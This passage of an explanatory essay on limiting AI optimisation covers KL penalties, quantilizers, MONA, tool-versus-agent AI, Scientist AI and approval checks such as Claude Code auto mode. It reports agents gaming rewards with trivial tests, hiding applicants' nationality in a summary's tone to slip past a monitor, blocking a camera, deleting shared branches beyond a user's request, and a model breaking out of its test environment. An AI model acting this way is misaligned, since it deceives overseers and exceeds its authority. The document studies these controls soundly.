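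Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, Mixtral, which played a teacher talking to a student and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited its total KL for each conversation to 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing at all. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and receives half the maximum reward, so mutual silence scored reasonably well. Most of the teacher's KL came early, while it was establishing the silence. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the original teacher over the 10-nat one 85% of the time and over the 20-nat one 89% of the time.

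With a KL budget of 10 nats, a system can always do something that the base model would do only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a polite student with silence, so the system's behaviour probably differed much more from real people's than from the base model's. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so developers should limit the total KL rather than the average per token.

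Cohen and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence for the objection. No real system is the idealised predictor in their proof. Their experiment confirms that a system can, with only a small KL penalty, steer its base model into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, but it doesn't confirm that the most rewarding behaviour is generally simple. The behaviour it produced was also no worse than a teacher being rude. A defender of KL penalties could add that a small enough total budget would still work. With a budget of 3 nats, a system can't make an action certain if the base model would take it less than once in 20 times. But making a 1-in-10,000 move certain takes 9.2 nats, so a 3-nat budget would also exclude the ideas critics want to keep.

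A quantilizer has the same problem if its base distribution is also a learned imitation. The bound on its expected harm is then a multiple of the imitation's expected harm, not the person's. If the imitation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something the person would never do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it 10% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model, which keeps every explanation of the person's behaviour that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If any plausible explanation gives an action zero probability, the system can't take it. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. Limiting the system's KL divergence from this base model also limits its divergence from the real person, as long as the true explanation is among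 those kept. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and it would give up some performance. Cohen and colleagues aim for "decently-superhuman" ability without catastrophe and say they have "no roadmap to A+ performance".

### Setting the limit

Where mistakes do little harm, a developer can look for the level of optimisation at which quality peaks. Khalaf and colleagues describe a way to do this for best-of-n sampling using only one set of answers, each with a proxy score and a trustworthy judgement of quality. The developer can then calculate the expected quality for any n without a new experiment for each. They also tested a softer rule, which picks among the n answers at random but favours high scores. In a test where the proxy was wrong only on the top 5% of answers, the softer rule, properly tuned, gave about 10% better quality than ordinary best-of-n when n was about 50 or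 more.

Where a rare mistake could be very harmful, the harm bound is a better guide than the peak, because a few thousand judged answers will probably not include a one-in-a-million disaster. Suppose each decision by a skilled person causes $2 of expected harm, and a firm will accept at most $50 per decision from an AI system that samples from an accurate imitation of that person. The firm can then allow best-of-25. If average quality peaks at best-of-200, the firm gives up the improvement between 25 and 200 samples in return for the guarantee. A better reward model would raise answer quality at 25 samples, but the firm would need a safer base distribution to take more samples under the same guarantee.

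## Limiting how far ahead the system is trained to plan

Some reward hacks take several steps. An agent may weaken a check on its work and benefit only much later, and each step can look harmless to a reviewer who sees only that step. A developer can discourage such hacks by shortening the planning horizon, so that training ignores any reward that arrives after the current step. But a system trained only on immediate reward would also not learn to take useful actions whose benefits come later.

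In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep the useful preparation by training the system on the reward for its current step plus an overseer's estimate of how much that step will help later. The overseer can be a person or another model. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, where "myopic" means short-sighted. The method limits only what training rewards, so the finished system can still reason about the distant future and carry out long plans. It learns those plans from steps that made sense to the overseer.

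### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the first expression below. MONA replaces it with the second.

ordinary training: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ × r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² × r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γ^(T−i) × r(s_T, a_T)]

MONA: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here i is the current step and T is the last. The situation at step i is sᵢ, the agent's action is aᵢ, and r is the reward for taking that action in that situation. E is the average over the ways the task might continue. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

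Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its reward in the second step is the share of its own tests that the program passes. The overseer scores the tests in the first step. With invented numbers and no discount (γ = 1), the two methods favour different tests:

| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Later reward for the program | Total under ordinary training | Total for the first step under MONA |
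|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.06 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easy. Under MONA the later reward has no influence on the first step, so thorough tests score 0.03 higher. The overseer only has to rate trivial tests slightly less useful than thorough ones, even if it doesn't recognise the trick. If it scored both the same, MONA would favour neither, and the agent's choice would depend on its existing habits.

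MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the second step, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and it would earn full marks under either method. A chatbot can likewise flatter its user in a single reply. The agent also still has a reason to make each step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and prevent, because one step gives the agent less opportunity to interfere with the evaluation or to reach situations that nobody understands.

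Removing the incentive doesn't rule out longer hacks. An agent might have picked up a goal elsewhere in its training that leads it to carry one out, or the first step of a hack might look good for some other reason.

### Code and loans

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small settings. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. Both methods used the same feedback, so they differed only in whether the second step's reward influenced the first step.

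The coding task worked like the example above. The agent wrote ten tests, a second copy of the model scored them for correctness, and the agent then wrote the program. The model was already so good at such problems that training would have improved it little, so the researchers told the agent that it was a bad programmer.

Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a function that should remove consecutive duplicates from a list, it wrote tests that only checked whether an empty list gave an empty list. Its program then returned an empty list for every input.

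The agent trained with MONA scored lower on the observed reward, which was based on its own tests, but higher on separate tests that were not part of its training. The shorter horizon therefore improved capability as measured by the quality of the programs, as a well-placed limit on over-optimisation does.

The result may depend on the scorer. In episode 43 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the agent didn't write trivial tests, since they were correct. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the scoring model was slightly biased toward thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considers the bias realistic, because a person would also find ten copies of the same test odd. But the experiment shows MONA working with an overseer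 who favors thorough tests, and gives little evidence about whether it would work with an indifferent one.

In the loan task, the agent summarised an application and then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

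The MONA agent scored roughly that. The ordinary agent scored more, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either agent's summaries. When the researchers swapped only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's stayed the same. The ordinary agent had been conveying the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. It praised a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 for a very low ratio of debt to income, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant's margin was extremely low.

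The developers later noticed that in one run they had mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were nearly the same. They suspect that the model's earlier safety training had taught it not to mention nationality, so the agent found a hidden route even without a penalty.

Here MONA's predictions were 70% accurate, when higher accuracy was possible. The developer wanted this loss of accuracy, but the method would also have lost the benefit of a hidden signal that was harmless and useful. The short applications also made the task easier for MONA. The agent wasn't rewarded for putting helpful facts in its summary, but it had room to repeat nearly everything. Lindner expects that MONA would have performed worse with a long application and a short summary, unless the overseer also scored how complete the summary was.

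### The camera task

In the third setting, an agent moves around a grid of 16 squares and pushes boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects one going in. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then score twice. For the approval, the researchers used the expected future reward from each position for an agent that never blocks the camera.

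This task is simple enough to test every horizon from one move to all 50. With a horizon of M steps, the agent adds the rewards of the next M steps to the overseer's estimate of what follows. When the approval was accurate, a one-step horizon produced the intended behaviour, but long horizons led the agent to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, very short horizons left the agent incompetent, but some longer ones still worked. Lindner recalls that horizons of about 5 to 15 steps were safe and effective.

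Worse approval raises the lower end of that range, because the agent has to look further ahead to make up for the overseer's mistakes. The upper end depends on how many steps the hack takes, and longer horizons remained safe in a variant where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. Outside a toy problem, nobody knows the length of the shortest hack in advance. Random errors are also a mild test, since a real overseer may make the same mistake every time.

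A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable, but it can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first step chooses the better path by luck. If it counts two steps, it compares −9 with 9 and chooses the worse path. If it counts all three, it compares 91 with −91 and chooses the better path again. Developers therefore need to test the agent at several horizons, as they would at several compute budgets, instead of assuming that each extra step helps.

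### What happens with a less perfect overseer

The camera task relied on an overseer with built-in knowledge of how to do the job, which a developer would rarely have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with one that learned from recorded examples. Two simple statistical models estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the chance that it would lead to hacking, and the overseer's approval was the first estimate minus the second.

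| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they confirm its published result without repeating the training. The last row is a single new run. In the other 88.1% of cases, the agent in that run neither hacked nor did the job.

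The fall from 99.9% to 11.9% may not be due only to the imperfect overseer, because the agent with the perfect overseer also trained for about 650 times as many steps. A fair comparison would train both for the same number of steps. The shorter training also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, and that longer training might bring back either the missing capability or the hacking. These results all come from a grid of 16 squares with two boxes.

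### How the hack can return through the approval

Approval protects against hacks that take several steps only if it is independent of the results they produce. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model finish each application from the agent's summary, then using the score of the copy's decision as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. The agent was still trained to plan only one step ahead, but its reward for that step now depended on the final decision.

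An overseer who predicts results very well can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer is a prediction market in which traders bet on the agent's final score. Some traders may notice that an odd step will lead to a high score and bet accordingly, without mentioning that the score will be undeserved. The developer would then unknowingly reward the first step of a hack.

Filan raises a related objection, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo had made in 2020. People judge a step by imagining where it leads, and the imagined result can fool them just as the real one could. In Filan's version, the danger is an overseer who foresees the high score but not the trick that produces it. An overseer who can't foresee the score, or who foresees both the score and the trick, is safe. Filan's example is an agent that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some target. The overseer can correctly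 expect the company or program to hit the target without knowing how it will do so.

Lindner agrees that this could happen, especially with prediction markets, but thinks it unlikely when a person reasons through the steps, because an overseer who can predict the outcome usually has some idea of how the plan leads to it. This argument is weakest for the most capable systems, since their overseers will more often have to trust a plan they can't follow in detail.

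The safest form of approval in the researchers' ranking rewards a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task themselves. The researchers consider this too restrictive for most purposes. They think the overseer should often estimate a step's usefulness assuming that the agent, which may be more skilled than the overseer, will continue from there.

### What the shorter horizon costs

Farquhar and colleagues say that agents trained with MONA don't learn harmful strategies that people can't understand, but also don't learn "incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good". They think AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, though Filan doubts that experts would have rejected the move once they saw it.

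How much capability the system loses depends on how well the overseer can judge the task, not on how well the overseer can do it. The researchers prove that if the approval equals the future reward a given expert would earn after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as that expert. If the approval equals the future reward of the best possible agent, the MONA agent loses nothing. People can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, a difference known as the verification gap. Lindner can tell that many research proposals are good but would not have thought of them, and expects a system trained on such judgements to become a much better researcher than its judge, though nobody has shown this yet.

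Gathering the approval also costs money, because someone has to judge every step, not just the finished work. Lindner suspects this expense outweighs what the simpler training saves on computation. But in some experiments, early feedback helped the agents find good first steps sooner, so they may need fewer attempts.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the day, because they judged the possible harm to be limited. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, except where a developer can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Training an agent against a weak monitor can make its failures harder to detect. If a scanner catches an agent sending malicious code, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would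 earn no extra approval.

The premise that harm is limited has weakened since then. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a MIRI report, finds that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways. This strengthens the case for testing MONA on realistic agents, but it doesn't show that the benefit now exceeds the loss in capability, because no experiment described here measured either on a long, realistic task.

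### Choosing the length of a step

A step can be one click, one reply or a day's work, and its size largely determines what MONA prevents. Lindner points out that ordinary chatbot training already resembles MONA with one reply as the step, because people rate replies one at a time. For an agent that might work for a day, Lindner suggests letting it work for an hour and then judging whether its approach is good.

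Lindner recommends choosing the longest step in which the system can't do catastrophic harm or set up something the developer can't recover from. Longer steps let the system discover better strategies from real results. Farquhar and colleagues add that the overseer must be able to evaluate a whole step accurately. The shorter of the two lengths is the limit. To find these two lengths, a developer can list the ways the system might cause harm, estimate how long each would take, and then test how reliably overseers judge work of different lengths.

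Suppose an agent maintains a company's database and would need about three hours to ruin both the data and the backups. Reviewers catch nearly all planted faults when they check one hour of the agent's work, but miss many when they check two. One hour is a sensible step, so an eight-hour job needs eight judgements. With five-minute steps it would need 96, and the agent would have less room to find a better method. But if a single command could ruin both the data and the backups, no useful step would be short enough to prevent it, and the developer would have to remove the agent's permission to run that command.

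Tools that help people review AI work could lengthen the safe step by making longer stretches of work easier to judge. Greater capability tends to shorten it, because a more capable system can do more damage in the same time. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the safe step may be short enough to be a serious constraint for strongly superhuman systems.

### A proposed test in Go

Nobody knows how much capability a system loses on a hard task when it is trained with MONA. Filan suggests measuring this in Go. A developer would train a program like AlphaGo, but with approval from a model that judges positions about as well as a 5-dan amateur, a strong player who would still lose easily to professionals. The developer would then measure how far the program surpasses the model that judged it.

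Because a Go game gives a reward only at the end, a perfectly trained program with a one-move horizon would play whichever move led to the position its judge liked best. If the judge is a 5-dan player, the program's lead over a 5-dan player would show how much better such a player is at assessing positions than at finding moves. Training further versions with horizons of 10 or 50 moves would show how much strength each extension recovers. Filan notes that some computer openings look wrong to people but make sense after about ten more moves, in a game that typically lasts around 200. The experimenters would also have to switch off the programs' search during the comparison, since search itself looks ahead.

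Lindner called it a great proposal and said that open-source versions of AlphaGo make it feasible, though the training would still take a lot of computing power. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a result. Because the score in Go has no flaw to exploit, the test would measure only how much capability the system loses with a shorter horizon. Measuring the harm that a shorter horizon prevents would require a second task with a flawed score and a reliable way to check the true result.

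## Deciding whether the system may act or only advise

The limits discussed so far restrict how much a system computes, how hard it optimises or which rewards shape its training. A developer can instead remove only the system's power to act, so that it works out what to do and a person decides whether to do it. Writers on AI safety call such a system a tool or an oracle, and one that carries out its own plans an agent. Since at least 2012 they have argued about how much of its value a strong system would keep if it could only advise.

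### The case for a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for assuming that any very capable AI would be an agent. His counterexample, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

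Karnofsky says that agents and tools both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it along with its likely consequences. Most software keeps these steps separate enough for a programmer to replace acting with reporting, so he expected that very capable AI could run as a tool too. He thought such a tool would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe", because neither calculating nor reporting rewards the program for misleading its user.

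Some objected that a system has to act to gather data. Karnofsky answered that a tool can report which data it lacks and how to get them, and that people could stop reviewing some kinds of request once experience had shown them to be safe. Others objected that somebody would build agents anyway to gain power. He replied that such a person would probably ignore theories of safe agents too, so the remedy is security that stops people from launching such agents.

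### What reading the plan achieves

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the tool design was not obviously the right one and was less safe than it sounded, though he did not reject it. He worried most about the step where the system reports its recommendation to its users. If a chess program recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users can't work out whether the protein will fold as predicted. They can make the protein and test it, but that takes time, and many plans can't be tested this way.

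If a designer required the plans to be understandable, the program would have to choose its explanations by predicting their effect on the user. If it scored explanations by their outcomes, a false one that led the user to the right action would score as well as a true one. Reporting a plan also doesn't correct a flawed proxy used to select it, and only gives a person a chance to notice the flaw.

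In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong raises another difficulty. Suppose a company asks a tool how best to reach a goal with the company's resources, which include the tool itself. For almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this only as a side effect, or it might lead the company to consult the tool so often and follow its advice so closely that human involvement no longer matters. A commenter objected that a tool instructed to do something and then stop would not create an agent that keeps going. Armstrong replied that the tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still create an agent. He left open how far his simplified case applies to real systems.

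If Armstrong is right, the best plan for many goals is to run the system as an agent, which an advice-only rule excludes, as critics of limits would expect. A plan that openly recommends this does no harm because the company can refuse it, so the danger comes from plans whose effect nobody recognises.

A developer can turn a language model that only advises into one that acts just by connecting it to software that runs its commands. Training for hard tasks may also make models more inclined to take the initiative. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Withholding the means to act is therefore a firmer limit than telling a model to give only advice.

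### Whether people are the slow step

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes two claims. The first is the economic claim that, because people are slow, businesses and armies that let their systems act will outcompete those that don't.

The argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people take a share p of the time a job now needs, and a system does the rest s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

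1 / (p + (1 − p) / s).

| Share of the original time taken by people | System 10 times faster | System 100 times faster | System instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A human step slows a job proportionally more as the system gets faster. If the step takes 10% of the job's original time and the system does the rest 10 times faster, removing the step would make the job about twice as fast. If the system does the rest 100 times faster, removing the step would make the job about 12 times as fast.

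The formula describes how long one job takes, but a company that cares about total output can hire more reviewers and run more jobs at once. The formula also matters little when outside events take up most of the time. If a drug trial lasts three years and doctors spend a week deciding whether to start it, removing the doctors from that decision saves less than 1% of the time.

High-frequency trading is close to the opposite extreme, and Gwern reports that no profitable firm there can keep many people in the loop. But when faulty software at Knight Capital made unwanted trades in 2012, having few people involved made it hard for anyone to find the fault and step in, and the firm lost more than $400 million in under an hour.

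Gwern concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare two self-driving car companies. Waymo expanded conservatively and has so far done better than Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Waymo's cars are also agents, so the comparison supports careful deployment rather than advice-only systems.

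### Whether agents learn more

Gwern's second claim matters more to the critics because it concerns what a system can discover. An agent can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run next. A system that learns only from the data people give it spends much of its training on cases it already predicts well.

Suppose an alloy cracks above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a laboratory wants to find that temperature to within about one degree. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of 1,000 tests. A system that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs only ten, because each test halves the range. Similarly, in a simple case of the theory Gwern cites, choosing the examples cuts the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

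But the system could choose each temperature and leave the test to a technician. If every approval took a day, the work would take ten days, which is slow but still far better than running 1,000 random tests. The loss here is time, as in Gwern's first claim, and Karnofsky's answer about data collection is correct here.

That answer is weaker when learning takes a huge number of attempts. A robot arm moving at random almost never grips anything, so it has to build on its own best attempts, and it makes too many for people to approve each movement. People could still approve the whole series of attempts in advance and confine it to a simulator or a closed room.

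Many of the choices on Gwern's list also happen entirely inside the computer. Transformers select which parts of the text to attend to for every token they produce, even when their only output is advice. AlphaGo, which Gwern cites as evidence for agency, practised only in a simulator, and a person placed its stones in Seoul. An advice-only rule would not have weakened its play, as long as the person always followed the advice.

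Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always choose not to act. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't account for harm. Gwern acknowledges that agents can need much more computation to train, and points readers to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically anyway.

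### A system built only to predict

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI, a system designed to be intelligent without being an agent. They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of actions open to the system, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. They argue that the worst dangers require all three, so removing one would prevent most of those dangers. Their design removes goals and restricts the system's actions to reporting probabilities.

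A Scientist AI has one component that generates theories to explain the data and another that combines them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. This would let the system help design experiments without being an agent. For instance, if two theories of a disease predict different results from a blood test, the test is worth running. A Scientist AI could also check the actions that other systems propose. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes deploying a software patch, and the predictor first estimates the likely consequences.

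Bengio and colleagues promise only "many of the benefits" of AI and accept that many human tasks require agency. They concede that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do, following its advice, and reporting the results back to it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the safety argument. Training must never reward or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its predictions. Any agency sits in separate code that people can inspect. Their main theorem says that

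chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

They group untrained predictors by how well each one fits the data. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. They expect both to be small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors, and nothing in training rewards that coordination. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires the predictor to miss the danger in 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If each miss had a 1% chance and the misses were independent, the chance of all 10,000 misses would be 10^−20,000.

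The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Real errors could well be linked, since one mistaken belief about emotional dependence might cause most of the misses. Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice, so the theorem shows what a developer would have to establish but doesn't certify any particular system.

The proposed safety check could also withhold a valuable answer while preventing almost no harm. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), by more than a set amount, where p is the probability of harm. For small risks, the increase depends on the ratio of the probabilities with and without release. A rise from 1 in 10 million to 2 in 10 million therefore counts about as much as a rise from 1% to 2%, unless the two smaller probabilities fall below a floor that the designers choose.

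Bengio and colleagues answer the worry that agents would outcompete such a system by arguing that the surrounding code can still search databases or run tools for it. They rule out training the predictor on feedback from its own actions. Results of past actions can enter the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. This restriction gives up much of the trial and error that made AlphaGo strong. They argue that the predictor could keep an ordinary language model's predictive power, but they do not test this.

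### Accepting some autonomy

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues against combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would allow agents that lack high generality or high intelligence. An auction bidding program, for example, is autonomous but narrow and not very capable. A small language model is general but weak, and AlphaGo is highly capable at one game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and need more care. He would prohibit systems that fully combine all three, partly through the compute caps described earlier.

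Aguirre thinks that "we may lose surprisingly little", because researchers with powerful tools could do most of what people want from AI, though he calls slower progress against disease "a real cost". His main argument is that people can lift a limit later, and he adds that almost everyone would still benefit. But about 60 million people die each year, so some 600 million would die during a ten-year wait, though nobody knows how many of them faster progress would have saved.

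Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control even without a prohibition. They concede that requiring human approval for every action "greatly diminishes the benefits of automation", and that people tend to end up rubber-stamping the requests or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer methods that let a system act within limits, such as regular audits, live monitoring, minimal permissions and automatic shut-offs.

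They think this sacrifices little capability because, in most fields, AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. They make an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as chess. They predict that AI won't forecast elections much better than trained people, because chance limits how accurate any forecast can be. Mathematics now looks like another exception. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked too fast for a person to approve each step. People did choose the problem and start the run, so the result still fits their picture of people directing powerful tools, but it doesn't fit a rule that keeps people involved throughout.

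### What people add to a strong system

Advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computer programs, shows how the value of a person's contribution changes as the programs improve. In Gwern's outline of its history, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level were winning by leaving most of the play to the program and choosing well among its suggestions. Around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

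In chess, a person's right to overrule the program went from an advantage to a handicap in roughly a decade. Chess is an extreme case, because its programs became far stronger than any person and its rules make clear what counts as winning.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for the same effect across 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was the stronger partner, while adding AI tended to raise it when the person was stronger. The losses came mainly from tasks that involved choosing between options. Tasks that involved creating something showed gains, though based on far fewer results. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly tested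 systems much weaker than today's.

In a later trial, *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full descriptions, the language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a group using whatever sources they liked.

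Part of that gap arose because people left out details when describing the problem to the model, so the gap doesn't measure their judgement alone. The models were also older. But an advice-only system has to act through its users, and testing the model by itself would have missed most of the loss.

### How much work systems finish alone

Google DeepMind's figures from October 2026 suggest that people remain deeply involved in coding. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

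The figure shows that few changes went through without people, but not how much time people spent on them. A one-line instruction and a day of rewriting both count as a contribution, though under Amdahl's law the rewriting would limit the overall speed-up far more. DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. That could be because people were the slow step, or because the company was waiting for chips or for experiments to finish.

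The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects to complete without help and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

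A client who used Fable 5.2 without anyone checking the output would therefore receive substandard work on most projects. The index doesn't measure how much help the failed projects needed. A person might have been able to fix some in ten minutes, while others may have been worthless.

An invented example shows how the cost of keeping a person involved changes as agents improve. A freelancer charges $500 per project, each agent run costs $20, and a reviewer who catches every failure charges $50. When the agent fails, the freelancer does the project from scratch. Without the agent, 100 projects cost $50,000.

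| Agent's success rate | Cost of 100 projects | Share spent on review |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $55,750 | 9% |
| 21% | $46,500 | 11% |
| 41.3% | $36,350 | 14% |
| 95% | $9,500 | 53% |

At 2.5% the agent isn't worth using. At 41.3%, dropping the reviewer and the repeat work would save $34,350 but let through about 59 bad projects, so they are worth keeping if each bad project does more than about $585 of damage. At 95%, dropping them would save $7,500 and let through five bad projects, which raises that threshold to $1,500. Review therefore becomes harder to justify for ordinary work as the agent improves, but it remains worthwhile where a single failure is very expensive.

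### Comparing advice with action

A developer can measure the capability lost to an advice-only rule by giving the same jobs to people alone, to the system alone, and to people who receive the system's advice. The developer should record time and harm as well as quality. When the system works alone, it may need a simulator or a copy of the real data so that its mistakes do no damage.

The most useful cases for this decision are those in which a person rejects the system's advice. Where possible, the developer should carry out both choices and compare the results. If 100 rejections prevent 30 bad outcomes and block 5 good ones, the person's review is probably worth the delay. If they prevent 5 and block 30, the person is in the position of the chess players after 2007, and the case for limiting the system to advice depends on how bad those 5 outcomes would have been.

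## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

A developer can let a system act on its own and still require a person's approval for the few actions that could do serious harm. The developer then has to decide which actions those are and find out whether the reviewers would stop a bad one.

### Defining an extreme action

An extreme action is one that could do enough harm to justify making the system wait for a person. Developers usually define such actions by rule. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check for its coding agent, looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes more than twenty default rules, which cover actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security (by switching off logging, for example), rely on code or services the agent has no reason to trust, or bypass the safeguards on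 shared systems.

Anthropic instructs the check to judge whether a command is extreme by what it would do, because similar commands can have very different effects. A command that harmlessly deletes a scratch file could resemble one that wipes a live customer database. Sending code to a team's private store is routine, but sending it to a public site is a leak. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the check examines the script. The check also considers whether the user authorised the action. In one incident, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block that deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

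Rules cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to list. A general measure of impact might catch others. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose one called attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action for changing what the agent could achieve afterwards. The designer picks a set of other goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could still earn on that goal after taking action a in situation s, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the reward it could still earn after doing nothing. The agent then maximises

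R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for its real task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Pushing a crate into a corner where nobody can get it out affects many goals, so it carries a large penalty. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to discourage such side effects. The objection is that useful actions also have a large impact. In these tests, finishing the task ended the run and reduced every other goal's value to zero, so the agent's net reward for finishing was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, it never finished. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe the general dilemma: too little conservatism permits unsafe actions, and too much paralyses the agent.

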